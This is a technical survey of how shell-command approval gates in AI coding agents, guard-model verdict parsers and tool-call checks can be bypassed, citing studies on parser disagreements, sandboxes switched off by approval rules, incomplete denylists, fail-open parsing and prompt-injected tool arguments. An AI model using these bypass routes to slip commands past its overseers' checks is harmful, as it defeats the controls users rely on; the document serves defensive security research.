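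It is hard for a guard to expand a command itself, because expansion and execution depend on each other. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019) shows this dependence in a formal model of the shell language in POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems. The shell has to run an embedded command to get its output, so a guard can't find the final words without running part of the command it is supposed to judge. Even arithmetic inside a command can change a variable during expansion.

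Shells also behave differently from one another. The POSIX standard leaves shell behavior "unspecified" in 70 places and "undefined" in 17. While building their model, Greenberg and Blatt found bugs in four existing shells, in the standard and in its test suite. Even a guard whose parser follows POSIX exactly can interpret a command differently from the shell on the user's computer. Experienced programmers misjudge expansion too. Greenberg and Blatt cite a script from Steam, the video game store, that wiped users' hard drives because of such a mistake.

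In *QuoteBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how an extra round of shell parsing affects commands when there is no attacker. They saved the commands that models wrote for 56 small tasks, such as writing an exact piece of text to a file. They then ran each command both directly and through an additional shell, as can happen when an agent sends a command to a remote machine. The additional shell lowered the success rate by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points across the eight model configurations, although the commands the models wrote were identical.

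ShellCheck, which checks shell scripts for mistakes, flagged only 34.6% of the commands that failed solely because of the additional shell. It missed the others because each was well formed and would have worked if run directly. Correct escaping prevents all of these failures, but developers can add it only if they know that another shell will read the command. Likewise, a guard can't determine from a command's text how many shells will read it.

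### Approving one thing and running another

Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, calls the usual arrangement in coding agents a parse-then-shell gate. It has a parser, a set of rules and a choice of confinement, meaning the limits that the operating system places on a running command. For a command string s, the gate works as follows:

1. It parses s into separate commands, parse(s).
2. It applies its rules to them. The verdict is δ(s) = rules(parse(s)), which can be "allow", "ask" or "deny".
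3. If the verdict is "allow", it sends the original string s to a shell, under the confinement κ(s).

The gate checks a parsed version of the command but passes the original text to the shell, which parses it again. All eight coding agents in Li's study work this way.

Li defines failure by what a command does to the computer, rather than how it looks. Let Eff(s, σ) be the set of programs that start and lasting changes to files when Bash runs s in state σ without confinement. A violation occurs if δ(s) = allow and Eff(s, σ) contains an effect that the policy forbids.

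A violation can arise at three boundaries, and sometimes at more than one:

- At the parsing boundary, the gate and Bash disagree about where a command ends or which words it contains, and the gate allows the command because of that disagreement.
- At the boundary with the called program, the gate and Bash agree on the commands and words, but the program's arguments, settings supplied with the command, or a redirection produce a forbidden effect.
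- At the confinement boundary, the command runs under the gate's chosen limits and does something that the user's configured sandbox would have prevented.

A parsing disagreement is a canonicalization gap in the ordinary sense. A confinement failure can occur even when the guard parses the command correctly, because approving the command changes the conditions under which it runs. The middle case depends on which component counts as the executor. If it is Bash, the guard parsed the command correctly, but if it is the called program, the guard may have treated an argument as a file to read while the program treated it as a file to write. In both cases the guard needs information beyond the shell's grammar.

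### Eight coding agents compared with Bash

Li ran each product's own checker, unmodified, on thousands of commands. Li also ran the same commands in Bash, inside an isolated Linux container without network access, and recorded which programs started and which files changed. The main policy, which was read-only, permitted 18 programs for inspecting files, six read-only Git functions and limited use of two other tools. It forbade all other programs and any lasting change to a file. Li kept only the commands that had a forbidden effect when Bash ran them, which left 4,174 cases in six test sets.

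Li traced the failures to 17 root causes:

- Seven were parsing disagreements. In two products that use the same parsing library, the parser missed a second command completely, so even an explicit rule against that command had no effect.
- Five involved programs' arguments, settings supplied with the command, or redirections.
- Two involved confinement or the classification of dangerous commands.
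- One was a fault in how rules override each other. The checker noticed a risky construction and answered "ask", but a rule written by the user then changed the answer to "allow".
- Two were permissive defaults for running an agent unattended, which Li counts separately from defects.

Li reported the new defects privately on November 22, 2026, and is withholding the exact triggers while developers prepare fixes.

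In the worst confinement failure, approval rules disabled one product's read-only sandbox, the only protection that didn't depend on reading the command correctly. When Li tested the sandbox alone, it prevented lasting changes in all 55 cases of one test set. But if the user had also written rules that let inspection programs run without a prompt, a match with those rules switched the sandbox off. The rules matched 39 of the 55 cases.

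Li also had two language models operate the unmodified products and told them directly to run prepared commands. Forbidden effects occurred in all 16 combinations of product and model, and in 14 of these Li had configured rules that should have prevented them. The other two involved a product that allows shell commands by default when unattended. In nine of the 13 trials without a forbidden effect, the model had declined to run anything. These trials show that the failures can happen in real products, but they don't measure how often attackers would succeed, because Li told the models directly to run the commands.

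Li counted 171 public advisories about bypassed shell approvals from July 2025 to October 2026. Ten mainstream coding agents account for 58 of them, and OpenClaw, the personal assistant whose path checks also failed, accounts for the other 113.

OpenClaw's large share may partly reflect closer scrutiny rather than much worse checks. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 advisories of all kinds between January 31 and mid-April 2026, and attributes part of the growth to a maturing disclosure process and more researchers. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) later lists 602. Another product may have few advisories because it has few flaws or because few people have looked for them.

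The same security analysis places 77 of the 470 advisories in the component that applies rules to commands. It attributes this concentration to one design assumption, that analyzing a command's text is enough to identify the command for security purposes.

### Would a better parser be enough?

Two of Li's test sets directly test whether a better parser would fix a gate that misreads commands. One contains 405 combinations of shell syntax, which mostly test parsing. The other contains the 55 cases already mentioned, in which every program is on the policy's allowlist and the forbidden effect comes from what the program does with its arguments or settings. The table lists the eight checkers, unnamed, from best to worst on syntax.

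| Checker | Syntax cases allowed | Program-behavior cases allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5% | 20 of 55 |
| B | 3.0% | 39 of 55 |
| C | 3.7% | 9 of 55 |
| D | 3.7% | 41 of 55 |
| E | 4.0% | 41 of 55 |
| F | 44.0% | 44 of 55 |
| G | 54.6% | 47 of 55 |
| H | 55.8% | 41 of 55 |

Five checkers allowed at most 4% of the syntax cases, so they parsed well but not perfectly. Three of those five still allowed at least 39 of the 55 program-behavior cases. Checker E did far better than checker H on syntax, but the two did equally badly on program behavior.

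The program-behavior cases use ordinary features documented in the programs' own manuals. A program for viewing files may also accept the name of a file to write to, or have an option or setting that starts another program. A rule that permits the program by name permits all of these features. In 18 of the 55 cases, the forbidden effect was launching another program.

Li ran into the same problem while building ShellPlan, a gate that runs exactly the plan it has approved, so no shell interprets the command a second time. An early prototype without rules for each program's arguments still allowed 32 of the 55 cases. Checker A, which had special checks for 15 programs, allowed 20. These checks looked for known dangerous arguments, so the developers had to anticipate each one. The isolated read-only sandbox prevented lasting file changes in all 55 cases without inspecting the commands.

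In *CARE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a guard that canonicalizes a shell command, parses it, and then scores its risk. They cite CVE-2025-66032, a flaw in Claude Code that let either shell rewriting or abbreviated options defeat the check for read-only commands. Their guard therefore starts by undoing several kinds of rewriting. On 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands, the version without a language model caught 75.91% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 1.82% of the safe ones.

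The researchers then removed one layer at a time and recorded the change in F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of dangerous commands a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The full version scored 84.99.

| Layer removed | F1 without it | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and structure | 83.20 | 1.79 |
| Known dangerous patterns | 75.49 | 9.50 |
| Where paths lead | 68.04 | 16.95 |
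| What commands do | 58.31 | 26.68 |

Knowing what commands do contributed about 15 times as much as analyzing their syntax. That ratio probably understates the value of parsing against an attacker, because most of the dangerous commands in this test weren't disguised to confuse a parser. The canonicalization step also stayed in place throughout. Even with good parsing, the full guard wasn't reliable. In another test, a model wrote 600 commands in response to harmful requests, and 37.33% of them got past the guard and succeeded in a sandbox.

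Parsing is still necessary, because a checker that misses a second command can't apply any rule to it, however detailed its information about programs. But Li's evidence shows that better parsing would not be enough, because the forbidden effects continued when the gate and the shell parsed every word the same way.

Even a guard with detailed information about the programs can't determine in advance what some commands will do. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, tested a gate that judges a structured description of an action, with its verb, its targets and the identity of the program, instead of the shell's text. A separate component produces that description from a command. If the command contains a construction whose results the component can't list without running it, such as an embedded command, the component marks the whole command as undecidable and the gate doesn't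 guess. Of 216 commands from an older test collection, 15 were marked undecidable.

Jing's tests check that the gate gives the same verdict to different spellings with the same effect. They also check that it gives different verdicts to the same spelling when its effect differs. A guard that only looks for suspicious text fails the second kind of test.

The gate also failed open once. A broken command made the expansion step fail, so the gate received an empty list of targets and allowed the command. It now refuses commands that it can't parse.

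A program's name also doesn't establish which program will run, since anyone who can copy a file can rename the copy. Jing's gate can recognize a renamed copy from a checksum of its contents, but only if somebody maintains a list of known programs and their checksums.

### Many commands, one effect

Agents also let users write their own rules, often as denylists of commands. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, collected 1,709 such lists, with 13,332 rules, from public projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. In these agents, a denylist takes priority over everything else. An allowlist lets some commands run without approval, and the user or a language model decides on the rest. Chen and Lin argue that the denylist provides most of the protection, because users approve 93% of the requests they see.

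The researchers wanted to know whether the lists block what their writers meant to block. They couldn't interview the writers, so they inferred the intent from the rules. If a list blocked at least one command that performs an operation on certain files, they assumed the writer wanted to prevent that operation. They considered the list incomplete if it let through any other command that does the same thing.

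To find such commands, the researchers had a language model read the manuals of the programs on a standard Debian Linux system and propose ways to perform seven file operations. They ran every proposal in a sandbox and kept those that had the intended effect. To test reading, for example, they put a secret marker in a file and checked whether it appeared in the output. The experiment took three hours and cost $25 in model use.

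Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were incomplete, depending on the operation. Repairing them would take a lot of additions:

| Operation to block | Average number of commands to add |
|---|---|
| Read a file | 217 |
| Create a file | 98 |
| Write to a file | 97 |
| Delete a file | 54 |
| Copy a file | 39 |
| Change the owner or group | 11 |
| Change the permissions | 3 |

A list's author would have to add 180 commands on average, and 603 in the worst case, to fully block every operation the list is meant to block. The average is below 217 because some lists aren't meant to prevent reading.

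This failure has a different cause from the parsing errors, since Chen and Lin assume that the agent matches every rule flawlessly. The folder "payroll" had 128 spellings, and case conversion reduced them all to one, so a single rule was enough. But the 217 commands that can display a file are different programs with different purposes, each with its own canonical form, so normalization will not merge them. A function that did merge them would be wrong, because most of them also do things the user wants to permit.

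Commands x and y can be equivalent in spelling or in effect, and the two are easy to confuse. They are equivalent spellings if the executor interprets them as the same command, so that e(x, σ) = e(y, σ). They are equivalent in effect, for the purposes of a rule, if Eff(x, σ) and Eff(y, σ) both contain what the rule is meant to prevent. Canonicalization deals with equivalent spellings, but a denylist has to cover every command with an equivalent effect.

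A developer can find out which problem a guard has by giving it the command as the executor interprets it. If the rules now refuse the command, the guard had misinterpreted it and needs better parsing. If they still allow it, the policy is too narrow. An incomplete denylist still allows the command because no rule covers it in any spelling. Li's program-behavior cases also get through if the rules check only the program's name, because the shell's interpretation contains the same name.

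Chen and Lin found that less popular commands were more likely to be missing from the lists, which suggests that list authors don't know them. Commands with several uses also went unblocked by more lists, a median of 664 lists against 281 for commands with only one of the seven operations. List authors may leave these out deliberately because blocking them would interrupt ordinary work.

An attacker could find most of the omissions from the lists by reading introductory documentation, so obscure features were not the main cause. The researchers checked which operations each summary mentions in a popular collection of short command summaries. Of the commands whose summary mentions an operation, 40.1% could be used to bypass a list, compared with 5.7% of the others.

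Chen and Lin's results assume an attacker who knows the list and controls which commands the agent proposes, for example through prompt injection. A short list can still work well for an author who blocks the most common command for deleting files only to prevent accidents. Most of the projects are also small, with 1,629 of the 1,709 having fewer than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. But even in the most popular projects, the lists had a failure rate of at least 44.4% for every operation. The researchers also found an omission in a denylist that one agent's own developers maintain.

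The true rates are probably higher, because the language model can't have proposed every possible command and the study left out network operations, such as sending data to another computer. Few researchers have followed up on the problem. None of the agent-isolation papers covered in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* tested its own defense against a search for alternative commands like Chen and Lin's.

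An allowlist doesn't have to name every dangerous command, because it blocks anything its author didn't list. But Li's program-behavior cases show that permitting programs by name alone isn't enough. The rule has to specify which arguments and settings each program may receive, or the operating system has to limit what the program can change.

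## What goes wrong when code checks a model's labels or tokens?

Nobody can list every dangerous command, so some developers use a guard model, a language model that classifies text as harmful or acceptable. A guard model can often recognize a harmful request in wording that no rule covers. But it outputs its classification as text, which ordinary code has to convert into "allow" or "deny". If the code misreads that text, the application may allow a request the model correctly classified as harmful. This error resembles a canonicalization gap, except that the mismatch is between two parts of the guard, the model and the code that reads its output.

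### What guard models write

The published formats have little in common:

- Meta's Llama Guard 3 writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes from S1 to S14 for the kinds of harm. This description comes from *Llama Guard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation for any-guardrail, a library that gives many guard models one interface.
- WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, gives yes-or-no verdicts on three points, according to Mozilla.ai's *WildGuard*: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal and whether the response is harmful.
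- *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a model that writes a short code for a single category. The code "sec" means safe, and "dw" means dangerous weapons.
- *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a verdict with several labelled lines, and the prompt tells the model to write nothing else.

A model's "yes" can mean opposite things in different tasks. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers* documents a function that treats "yes" as a reason to block. In a fact-checking task in the same library, "yes" means the content is acceptable, so that task's code has to invert the function's result.

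Some models also have a third label. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes models from the Qwen team that can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", the last for content whose harmfulness depends on context. Someone has to decide what the code does with "controversial". On Aegis, a set of English prompts, the mid-sized model's F1 score was 90.8 when the researchers counted "controversial" as unsafe and 76.3 when they counted it as safe. On a set from OpenAI, the score was 68.3 when they counted it as unsafe and 80.7 when they counted it as safe. The people who labelled the two sets had followed different policies, so no single setting was best for both.

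### Three ways to recognize "safe"

Llama Stack is Meta's open-source framework for building applications on language models. Its 2025 code change *feat: Add moderations create api* removes spaces from both ends of the Llama Guard model's verdict and checks whether the rest is exactly "safe". If the code finds neither that nor an "unsafe" verdict, it stops with an error. A later Llama Stack edit, *remove unwanted*, ignores capitalization and checks only whether the verdict starts with "safe". Mozilla.ai's library uses a looser test for the same model, blocking the text if the verdict contains "unsafe", regardless of capitalization, and otherwise allowing it.

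The table applies the three tests to one normal verdict and five invented ones.

| Verdict | Equals "safe" | Starts with "safe" | Doesn't contain "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Safe. | Error | Allow | Allow |
| The text is safe | Error | Error | Allow |
| Not safe | Error | Error | Allow |
| Safety violation | Error | Allow | Allow |
| (empty) | Error | Error | Allow |

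The exact comparison fails on a capital letter, a full stop or a few extra words, but in these examples it never allows a harmful text. The prefix test accepts more of the correct verdicts, but it repeats the mistake of the folder rule that accepted "/team/planning" because it began with "/team/plan". The third test allows everything in the table, including an empty reply.

Code that searches for keywords anywhere in the reply can misread the model's answer. NVIDIA's function looks for "safe", "unsafe", "yes" and "no". Since "unsafe" contains "safe", such code must compare whole words or look for "unsafe" first. NVIDIA's *Content Safety*, a guide to the same library, pairs this function with a prompt that asks for "Yes" or "No" and then a step-by-step explanation. The explanation can easily contain another of the keywords, and the result then depends on which one the code tests first. NVIDIA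 doesn't report such an error.

### When the code recognizes nothing

A parser also needs a rule for verdicts it doesn't recognize. If it allows a text only after a recognized "safe", it is using an allowlist of verdicts, and an unrecognized reply blocks the text. If it blocks a text only after a recognized "unsafe", it is using a denylist and fails open, meaning that an unrecognized reply lets the text through.

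Mozilla.ai's library fails closed for some guard models and open for others. Its code for WildGuard blocks the text and records a parsing failure when it can't find the verdict it needs. The documentation pages *Qwen3Guard* and *gpt-oss-safeguard* describe the same behavior for those models. The code for Llama Guard instead allows the text. A developer who switches guard models within the library may therefore also switch from failing closed to failing open.

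Llama Stack fails closed when Llama Guard returns an unexpected verdict, but fails open when it returns an unexpected category. If Llama Guard answers "unsafe" with a category code that isn't in Llama Stack's list, the 2025 version of Llama Stack logs a warning and reports the text as not flagged. The programmers explained in a comment that they didn't know what an unknown category code could correspond to. That justifies leaving the category blank, but not discarding the "unsafe" verdict. Mozilla.ai's library keeps unknown category codes without a description, so that new categories still appear in the result.

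A guard can fail open even when its verdict is clear. Pydantic, which makes tools for Python developers, lets them write a guard as a function that returns True to allow content and False to block it. If the function returns anything else, the software applies Python's truth test, which counts any non-empty text as true, so a guard that returns the label "unsafe" lets the content through. Pydantic documents this behavior, shows a warning when it happens and plans to raise an error instead.

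Reasoning models can also fail to return a verdict, because they write out their reasoning first and can reach the length limit before they finish. NVIDIA's library then logs a warning and continues with an empty verdict, which its parsers typically treat as unsafe. The default limit is 1,024 tokens, and NVIDIA tells developers to set one that fits both the reasoning and the verdict.

Stopping with an error is safe only if the surrounding software treats the error as a refusal. Mend's *error handling* documentation describes another guardrail library, which by default can let a request continue after a guardrail fails to run. The library marks the failure in its results, and a strict setting makes it raise an error instead.

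Parser defaults can also distort research. *CourtGuard* (2026) compares several guards, including x-Guard, which should put its verdict between tags. When x-Guard instead produced a long, educational analysis without category codes, the researchers' parser recorded "safe". On a harmful prompt, that counts as a miss, although x-Guard may not have given a verdict.

All of these defaults are known from the developers' and researchers' own descriptions, not from reports of attacks. Those descriptions don't measure how often guard models depart from their formats, so the practical risk of each default is hard to estimate.

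### Forcing the model to keep to the format

Constrained decoding prevents malformed verdicts instead of trying to interpret them. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the decoder picks one. A constrained decoder first removes every token that can't lead to a permitted output. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) defines the tokens that remain. Let L be the set of permitted outputs, V the vocabulary and x the text so far. The decoder permits

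c(x) = {v ∈ V : xvy ∈ L for some string y},

where y may be empty. L can be a short list or everything that fits a grammar, such as the grammar of JSON. The strict modes that model providers offer for tool calls rest on the same idea.

Suppose L contains only "safe" and "unsafe". At the start, the decoder permits the tokens "safe" and "un" but not "Safe" or "yes". After "un" it permits "safe", and the output must end after "safe". An exact comparison works for every finished verdict. But the decoder guarantees only that the text so far can become a permitted output, so a length limit can cut the output off at "un".

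*ChopChop* (2025) calls a constrained decoder sound if every output satisfies the constraint, and complete if it can produce every permitted output. Completeness also matters for security, because a decoder that could never produce the label "unsafe" would approve everything. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports soundness and completeness bugs even in carefully built, peer-reviewed systems. It offers a computer-checked proof for the core of one decoding method, GreatGramma, and lists the assumptions the proof depends on.

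Even a perfect decoder guarantees only the form of a verdict. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes constraints as controlling "form but not content" and warns that they can also suppress the deliberation that leads to a correct answer. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) scores structure and correctness separately for this reason, and finds that errors of meaning remain after structural errors are eliminated.

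Constrained decoding can hide a failure. Suppose that for some unusual text, a guard model gives a probability of 0.90 to beginning an explanation, 0.06 to "safe" and 0.04 to "un". The decoder removes the explanation and rescales the rest, so the probability of "safe" becomes 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.6. The code will most likely receive a well-formed "safe", although the model was far more likely to give no verdict. Without the constraint, the code would probably have received unrecognizable output, and a parser that fails closed would have blocked the text.

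The same problem can affect code that reads the model's probabilities instead of its text. Mozilla.ai's *ShieldGemma* describes this method for a guard model from Google. The library converts the scores of the tokens "Yes" and "No" into a probability of a violation, ignoring every other token, and by default blocks the text if that probability is at least 0.5. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), which tests Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, adds a safeguard. It records the two label tokens' share of the total probability, and if that share isn't close to 1, it counts a format failure instead of a verdict. In the example above, the share would be only 0.10, so the output would count as a format failure.

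### One text, several token sequences

Reading tokens instead of text also requires knowing exactly which tokens to expect. According to *Unread or Unenforced?*, WildGuard generates at least one other token before its verdict, so code that scores a label at the first token is scoring one that has almost no probability there. The label token also includes the space before the word, and the same word without the space is a different token.

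A small example shows why checks on tokens and checks on text can disagree. Take a vocabulary with only three tokens: a, b and ab. The text "ab" has two token sequences, [ab] and [a, b]. The text "abab" has four:

- [ab, ab]
- [ab, a, b]
- [a, b, ab]
- [a, b, a, b]

If a model's only tokens are a, b and ab, it can produce the text "ab" as either the single token ab or a followed by b. Each further "ab" doubles the number of possible token sequences, so ten in a row have 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If a guard forbids the token ab, the model can still produce a and then b, and the next program receives the text "ab". A guard that searches the decoded text would find it.

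A program can find a text's canonical tokenization, the sequence that the tokenizer itself would produce, by decoding any token sequence t for that text and encoding the result again:

f(t) = encode(decode(t)).

Let f(t) be the result of decoding a token sequence t into text and encoding that text again. The sequence is canonical if f(t) = t. If encoding and then decoding a text always restores it, f is idempotent. Constrained decoding doesn't ensure a canonical sequence, because the constraint c(x) depends only on the text so far. A decoder that permits "safe" as one token therefore also permits "sa" followed by "fe".

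Models often understand non-canonical token sequences. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, are surprisingly robust to token sequences that were absent from their training. Base models, which lack that training, also picked up the meaning but didn't continue the text fluently. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that robustness varies widely between languages, models and tasks, and that a model's overall strength doesn't fully explain it. An unusual tokenization can therefore defeat a check that compares token numbers without preventing a model from understanding the text. It might also change a guard model's verdict more in one language than in another, though that is an inference from these results.

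Many guards avoid the problem by accident. If the application sends a guard text, the guard's tokenizer encodes it again and the model's original token sequence is lost. Checks that run on the model's own tokens are still at risk.

### Checks on unfinished text

Chat applications usually display a reply while the model is still writing it. A guard must therefore either delay the display until the reply is complete or check incomplete text. If it checks "pay" and "roll" separately, a filter for the word "payroll" finds nothing. A filter for "plan" can act too soon, because those letters may turn out to be the start of "planning".

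If the longest string in a fixed list of forbidden strings has k characters, the filter must hold back the last k − 1 characters of text and check them again with the next piece. For "payroll", that means six characters. The filter should also normalize the text after joining the pieces, because joining can undo normalization.

A guard model has no fixed list, so no fixed number of characters is enough. The Qwen team trained a streaming version of Qwen3Guard that labels every token as it arrives. To find where each harmful reply in the training data became harmful, they cut it off after each token and had several models write continuations. They marked a token as harmful only if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model judged the text up to that point to be unsafe by itself.

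The streaming version flags a reply only after two harmful or controversial tokens in a row, which prevents false alarms from a single token. On average it scored about two points lower than the version that reads whole replies. For 86.0% of 813 test replies, its first flag fell within the sentence that human annotators had chosen. It had more difficulty with replies that included the model's reasoning, detecting the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 66.8% of 569 cases. An application that displays each token immediately may show the user part of the harmful text before the flag.

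*SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard that checks text one sentence at a time, so it doesn't have to classify partial words. The guard outputs its verdict before its explanation, which lets the application act without waiting for the explanation, but the application still has to wait for the tag that closes the verdict.

### Control tokens and ordinary text

Models also use control tokens, which are reserved vocabulary entries that mark structure, such as the end of the user's turn. Each has a printed form that a user can type. Depending on its settings, a tokenizer converts the typed characters into the single control token or into several ordinary tokens. The model processes the control token as structure and the ordinary tokens as content, but both can decode to identical text. A guard that checks only the text can't determine which the model will receive.

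Some guard models mark the parts of their prompt with ordinary text instead. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains that the tags around the sections of a Llama Guard prompt, such as the conversation under review, are not special tokens. If the conversation contains the same characters as a tag, no tokenizer setting will distinguish them from the real tag, so the application would have to detect or rewrite them before it builds the prompt. This risk follows from the format, and Meta's page doesn't describe it as a defect.

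Control tokens can cause errors even when the input contains no hostile text. The prompt formats in *Unread or Unenforced?* already include the token that marks the beginning of the input. If the tokenizer adds a second one, every later token moves by one position, and code that reads the verdict at a fixed position reads the wrong token.

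## Can an attacker get a model to write the form a check misreads?

In the parser tests on tool calls, researchers fed specially made text straight to the programs. An attacker who controls only a web page or a shared document can't do that, because a model has to read the text and write it into a tool call, and models don't always reproduce it exactly.

### Two chances to change the text

Suppose a web page lists payment details in which "amount" appears twice. A model that reads the page and fills in a payment call might copy both amounts, correct the page by keeping only one, decode an unusual spelling into plain letters, or refuse to make the call. The provider's interface can then change the model's output before returning it to the application. Some interfaces return the arguments exactly as the model wrote them, while others parse them first and return the result.

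Write m(d) for the text that a model writes after reading a document d, and r for the interface's rewriting. The guard and the executor then receive

x = r(m(d)).

The content attacker chooses d but not x. A parser disagreement helps this attacker only if the unusual form survives both m and r. The result of m can differ on every run.

Content attackers often have an easier option, which is to use untrusted text to get a model to make the expected call with a wrong value, such as a different recipient. The value is in plain form, so every parser reads it the same way. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that, without a defence, this attack worked in 93.06% of 144 cases with Qwen3.6-27B and in 57.64% with GPT-4o. An attacker therefore needs a parser disagreement only when a guard would block the plain value.

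### How exactly do models copy?

If a model copies each token correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, it copies n tokens perfectly with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.999, that is 98% for 20 tokens and 37% for 1,000. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses this effect to explain why perfect copies become rare beyond a certain length. It adds that training models to be helpful and concise can bias them toward summarizing long, repetitive text.

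*When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could copy text exactly from several kinds of document. Three small models averaged 76.86% on computer code but 13.71% on contracts. The best larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached 56.03% on contracts. The contract task also required finding the right clauses and putting them into JSON, so some of the failures may not be copying errors. When models failed, they typically wrote a wrong token in the middle of a passage or continued past its end. In one example, a model changed a capital letter to lower case inside a random key. Training on these tasks raised the small models' overall average from about 52% to 91%.

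In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro copied less accurately as a string became more repetitive. They suggest that a model copies by finding an earlier passage similar to what it has just written and continuing from there, which goes wrong when passages repeat. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) also reports accurate copies of random strings and failures on repetitive ones. In its tests, Qwen3.5 returned nothing for 112 repetitive strings but always returned something for the random ones.

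Models also correct what they copy. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) shows that models transcribing images of documents tend to fix misspelled words. An explicit instruction not to correct anything reduced the resulting errors by roughly 30–50% in two models.

None of this protects a guard much, because the unusual part of a tool call may be one short name, and models usually copy short text well.

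### What ten models wrote into the call itself

In November 2026, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested whether unusual forms survive, using six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and four models with downloadable weights. Each model had 25 trials. In each trial, it read a document that the researchers had written in the attacker's role, and then had to call a tool.

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz saw no repeated or disguised field name in the call itself in any of the 250 trials. But for seven of the ten models they couldn't see the raw text, because the interface or a routing service had already parsed it. A parsed call can usually hold only one value per name, so a model could have repeated a name without leaving a trace. The researchers had raw text for 75 trials, from two OpenAI models and Llama-4-Scout. They ran another 120 trials with four other wordings that asked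 for both copies of a name, and again found no repeats.

The missing raw text matters less for an application that uses one of the other seven interfaces, because the application also receives only the parsed call. But another company can run the same downloadable model with different software. One serving stack in the study removed exact repeats but kept several kinds of disguised names. The result therefore applies to these combinations of model and interface, not to language models in general.

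Models copied unusual values into their calls more often than unusual names. The document also contained a value with one letter written as a JSON escape. Four of the six commercial models copied this value into their calls in 99 of 100 trials. Qwen3.8-27B did so in 21 of 25 and Qwen3.5-9B in nine of 25, while the other four models never did.

These copies were harmless because the guard and the executor read the same value from each one. In gpt-5.5's raw text, 15 of the 25 copies contained the decoded word, and the other 10 contained the escape as ordinary characters, which a JSON parser does not decode.

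The researchers then tested a guard that blocked a file by name, and had each model write the call itself. In 100 of 120 trials, the model wrote a call that contained the attacker's file name in some form. The guard refused 72 of these calls and allowed 28, but none of the 28 created the blocked file. Anthropic's safety classifier stopped all ten requests to Claude Opus 5.5.

### JSON text inside an argument

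Some tools accept JSON text as the value of an argument, such as a block of settings to save. The first parser treats that text as an ordinary string, but the tool then parses it again, so characters that had no special meaning in the first parse can become field names or escapes in the second.

Models usually copied unusual names into such strings exactly, doing so in 81 of 86, 65 of 78 and 82 of 84 calls for three kinds of repeated or disguised name. When Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz replayed copied text through a guard and an executor with different parsers, the guard could approve one action while the executor read another.

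A plausible reason for the contrast is that models have learned what a tool call's structure should look like, but treat a string as content to reproduce. Still, across the three kinds of name, gpt-5.5 copied the name exactly in 29 of 30 calls, while Qwen3.8-27B did so in 19.

Few tools seem to work this way. In the survey of 5,778 tools, only 24 had descriptions that mentioned JSON text in a string. But none of them declared it in the schema, so a guard can't use the schema to find the strings that a tool will parse again.

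A malicious tool server has more influence than a content author, because models fill in the fields that a tool's schema declares.

### Obeying and copying are separate behaviours

Tests for prompt injection usually measure whether a model follows an attacker's instruction, which doesn't predict whether it will copy the attacker's text. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz gave the four downloadable models two documents that differed in one line. That line contained an instruction to choose a certain action in one document and an escaped value to copy in the other.

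| Model | Followed the instruction | Carried the value into the call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 of 25 | 19 of 25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 7 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

Qwen3.8-27B would get a perfect score on a test of resistance to this injected instruction, yet it usually passed along the attacker's text. Llama-3.3-70B followed the instruction but never passed along the text. Choosing a model for its resistance to injected instructions therefore tells a developer little about how it handles unusual text. Llama-3.3-70B's result doesn't show that it is safe either, since an attacker could tell it what to do.

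### Disagreements with no attacker

Models cause some disagreements in ordinary use. When a tool had an optional field with a default value, five of the six commercial models left the field out in all 40 of their calls. Each omission can trigger the disagreement over default values that the schema survey found.

OpenAI's strict mode, which forces calls to fit the schema, produced complete calls every time. According to OpenAI, strict mode requires every field, and developers make a field optional by also allowing null. One OpenAI interface converts each schema to strict mode when it can and otherwise falls back to "best-effort" calls, while another leaves strict mode off by default. The same tool can therefore receive complete calls through one interface and incomplete calls through the other. A null can also cause a disagreement if one component replaces it with the default and another keeps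 it.

Filling in defaults before the check may also cause a guard that is itself a model to block legitimate calls. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that judge tool-call arguments. All seven accepted correct values less often when nothing in their input stated what the value should be, and the affected values included defaults that the user hadn't mentioned.

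A model upgrade can change the raw text of a tool call without changing its meaning. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* explains that Claude models differ in how they escape Unicode characters and forward slashes, and tells developers never to match raw text. A filter that does match raw text may stop working after an upgrade.

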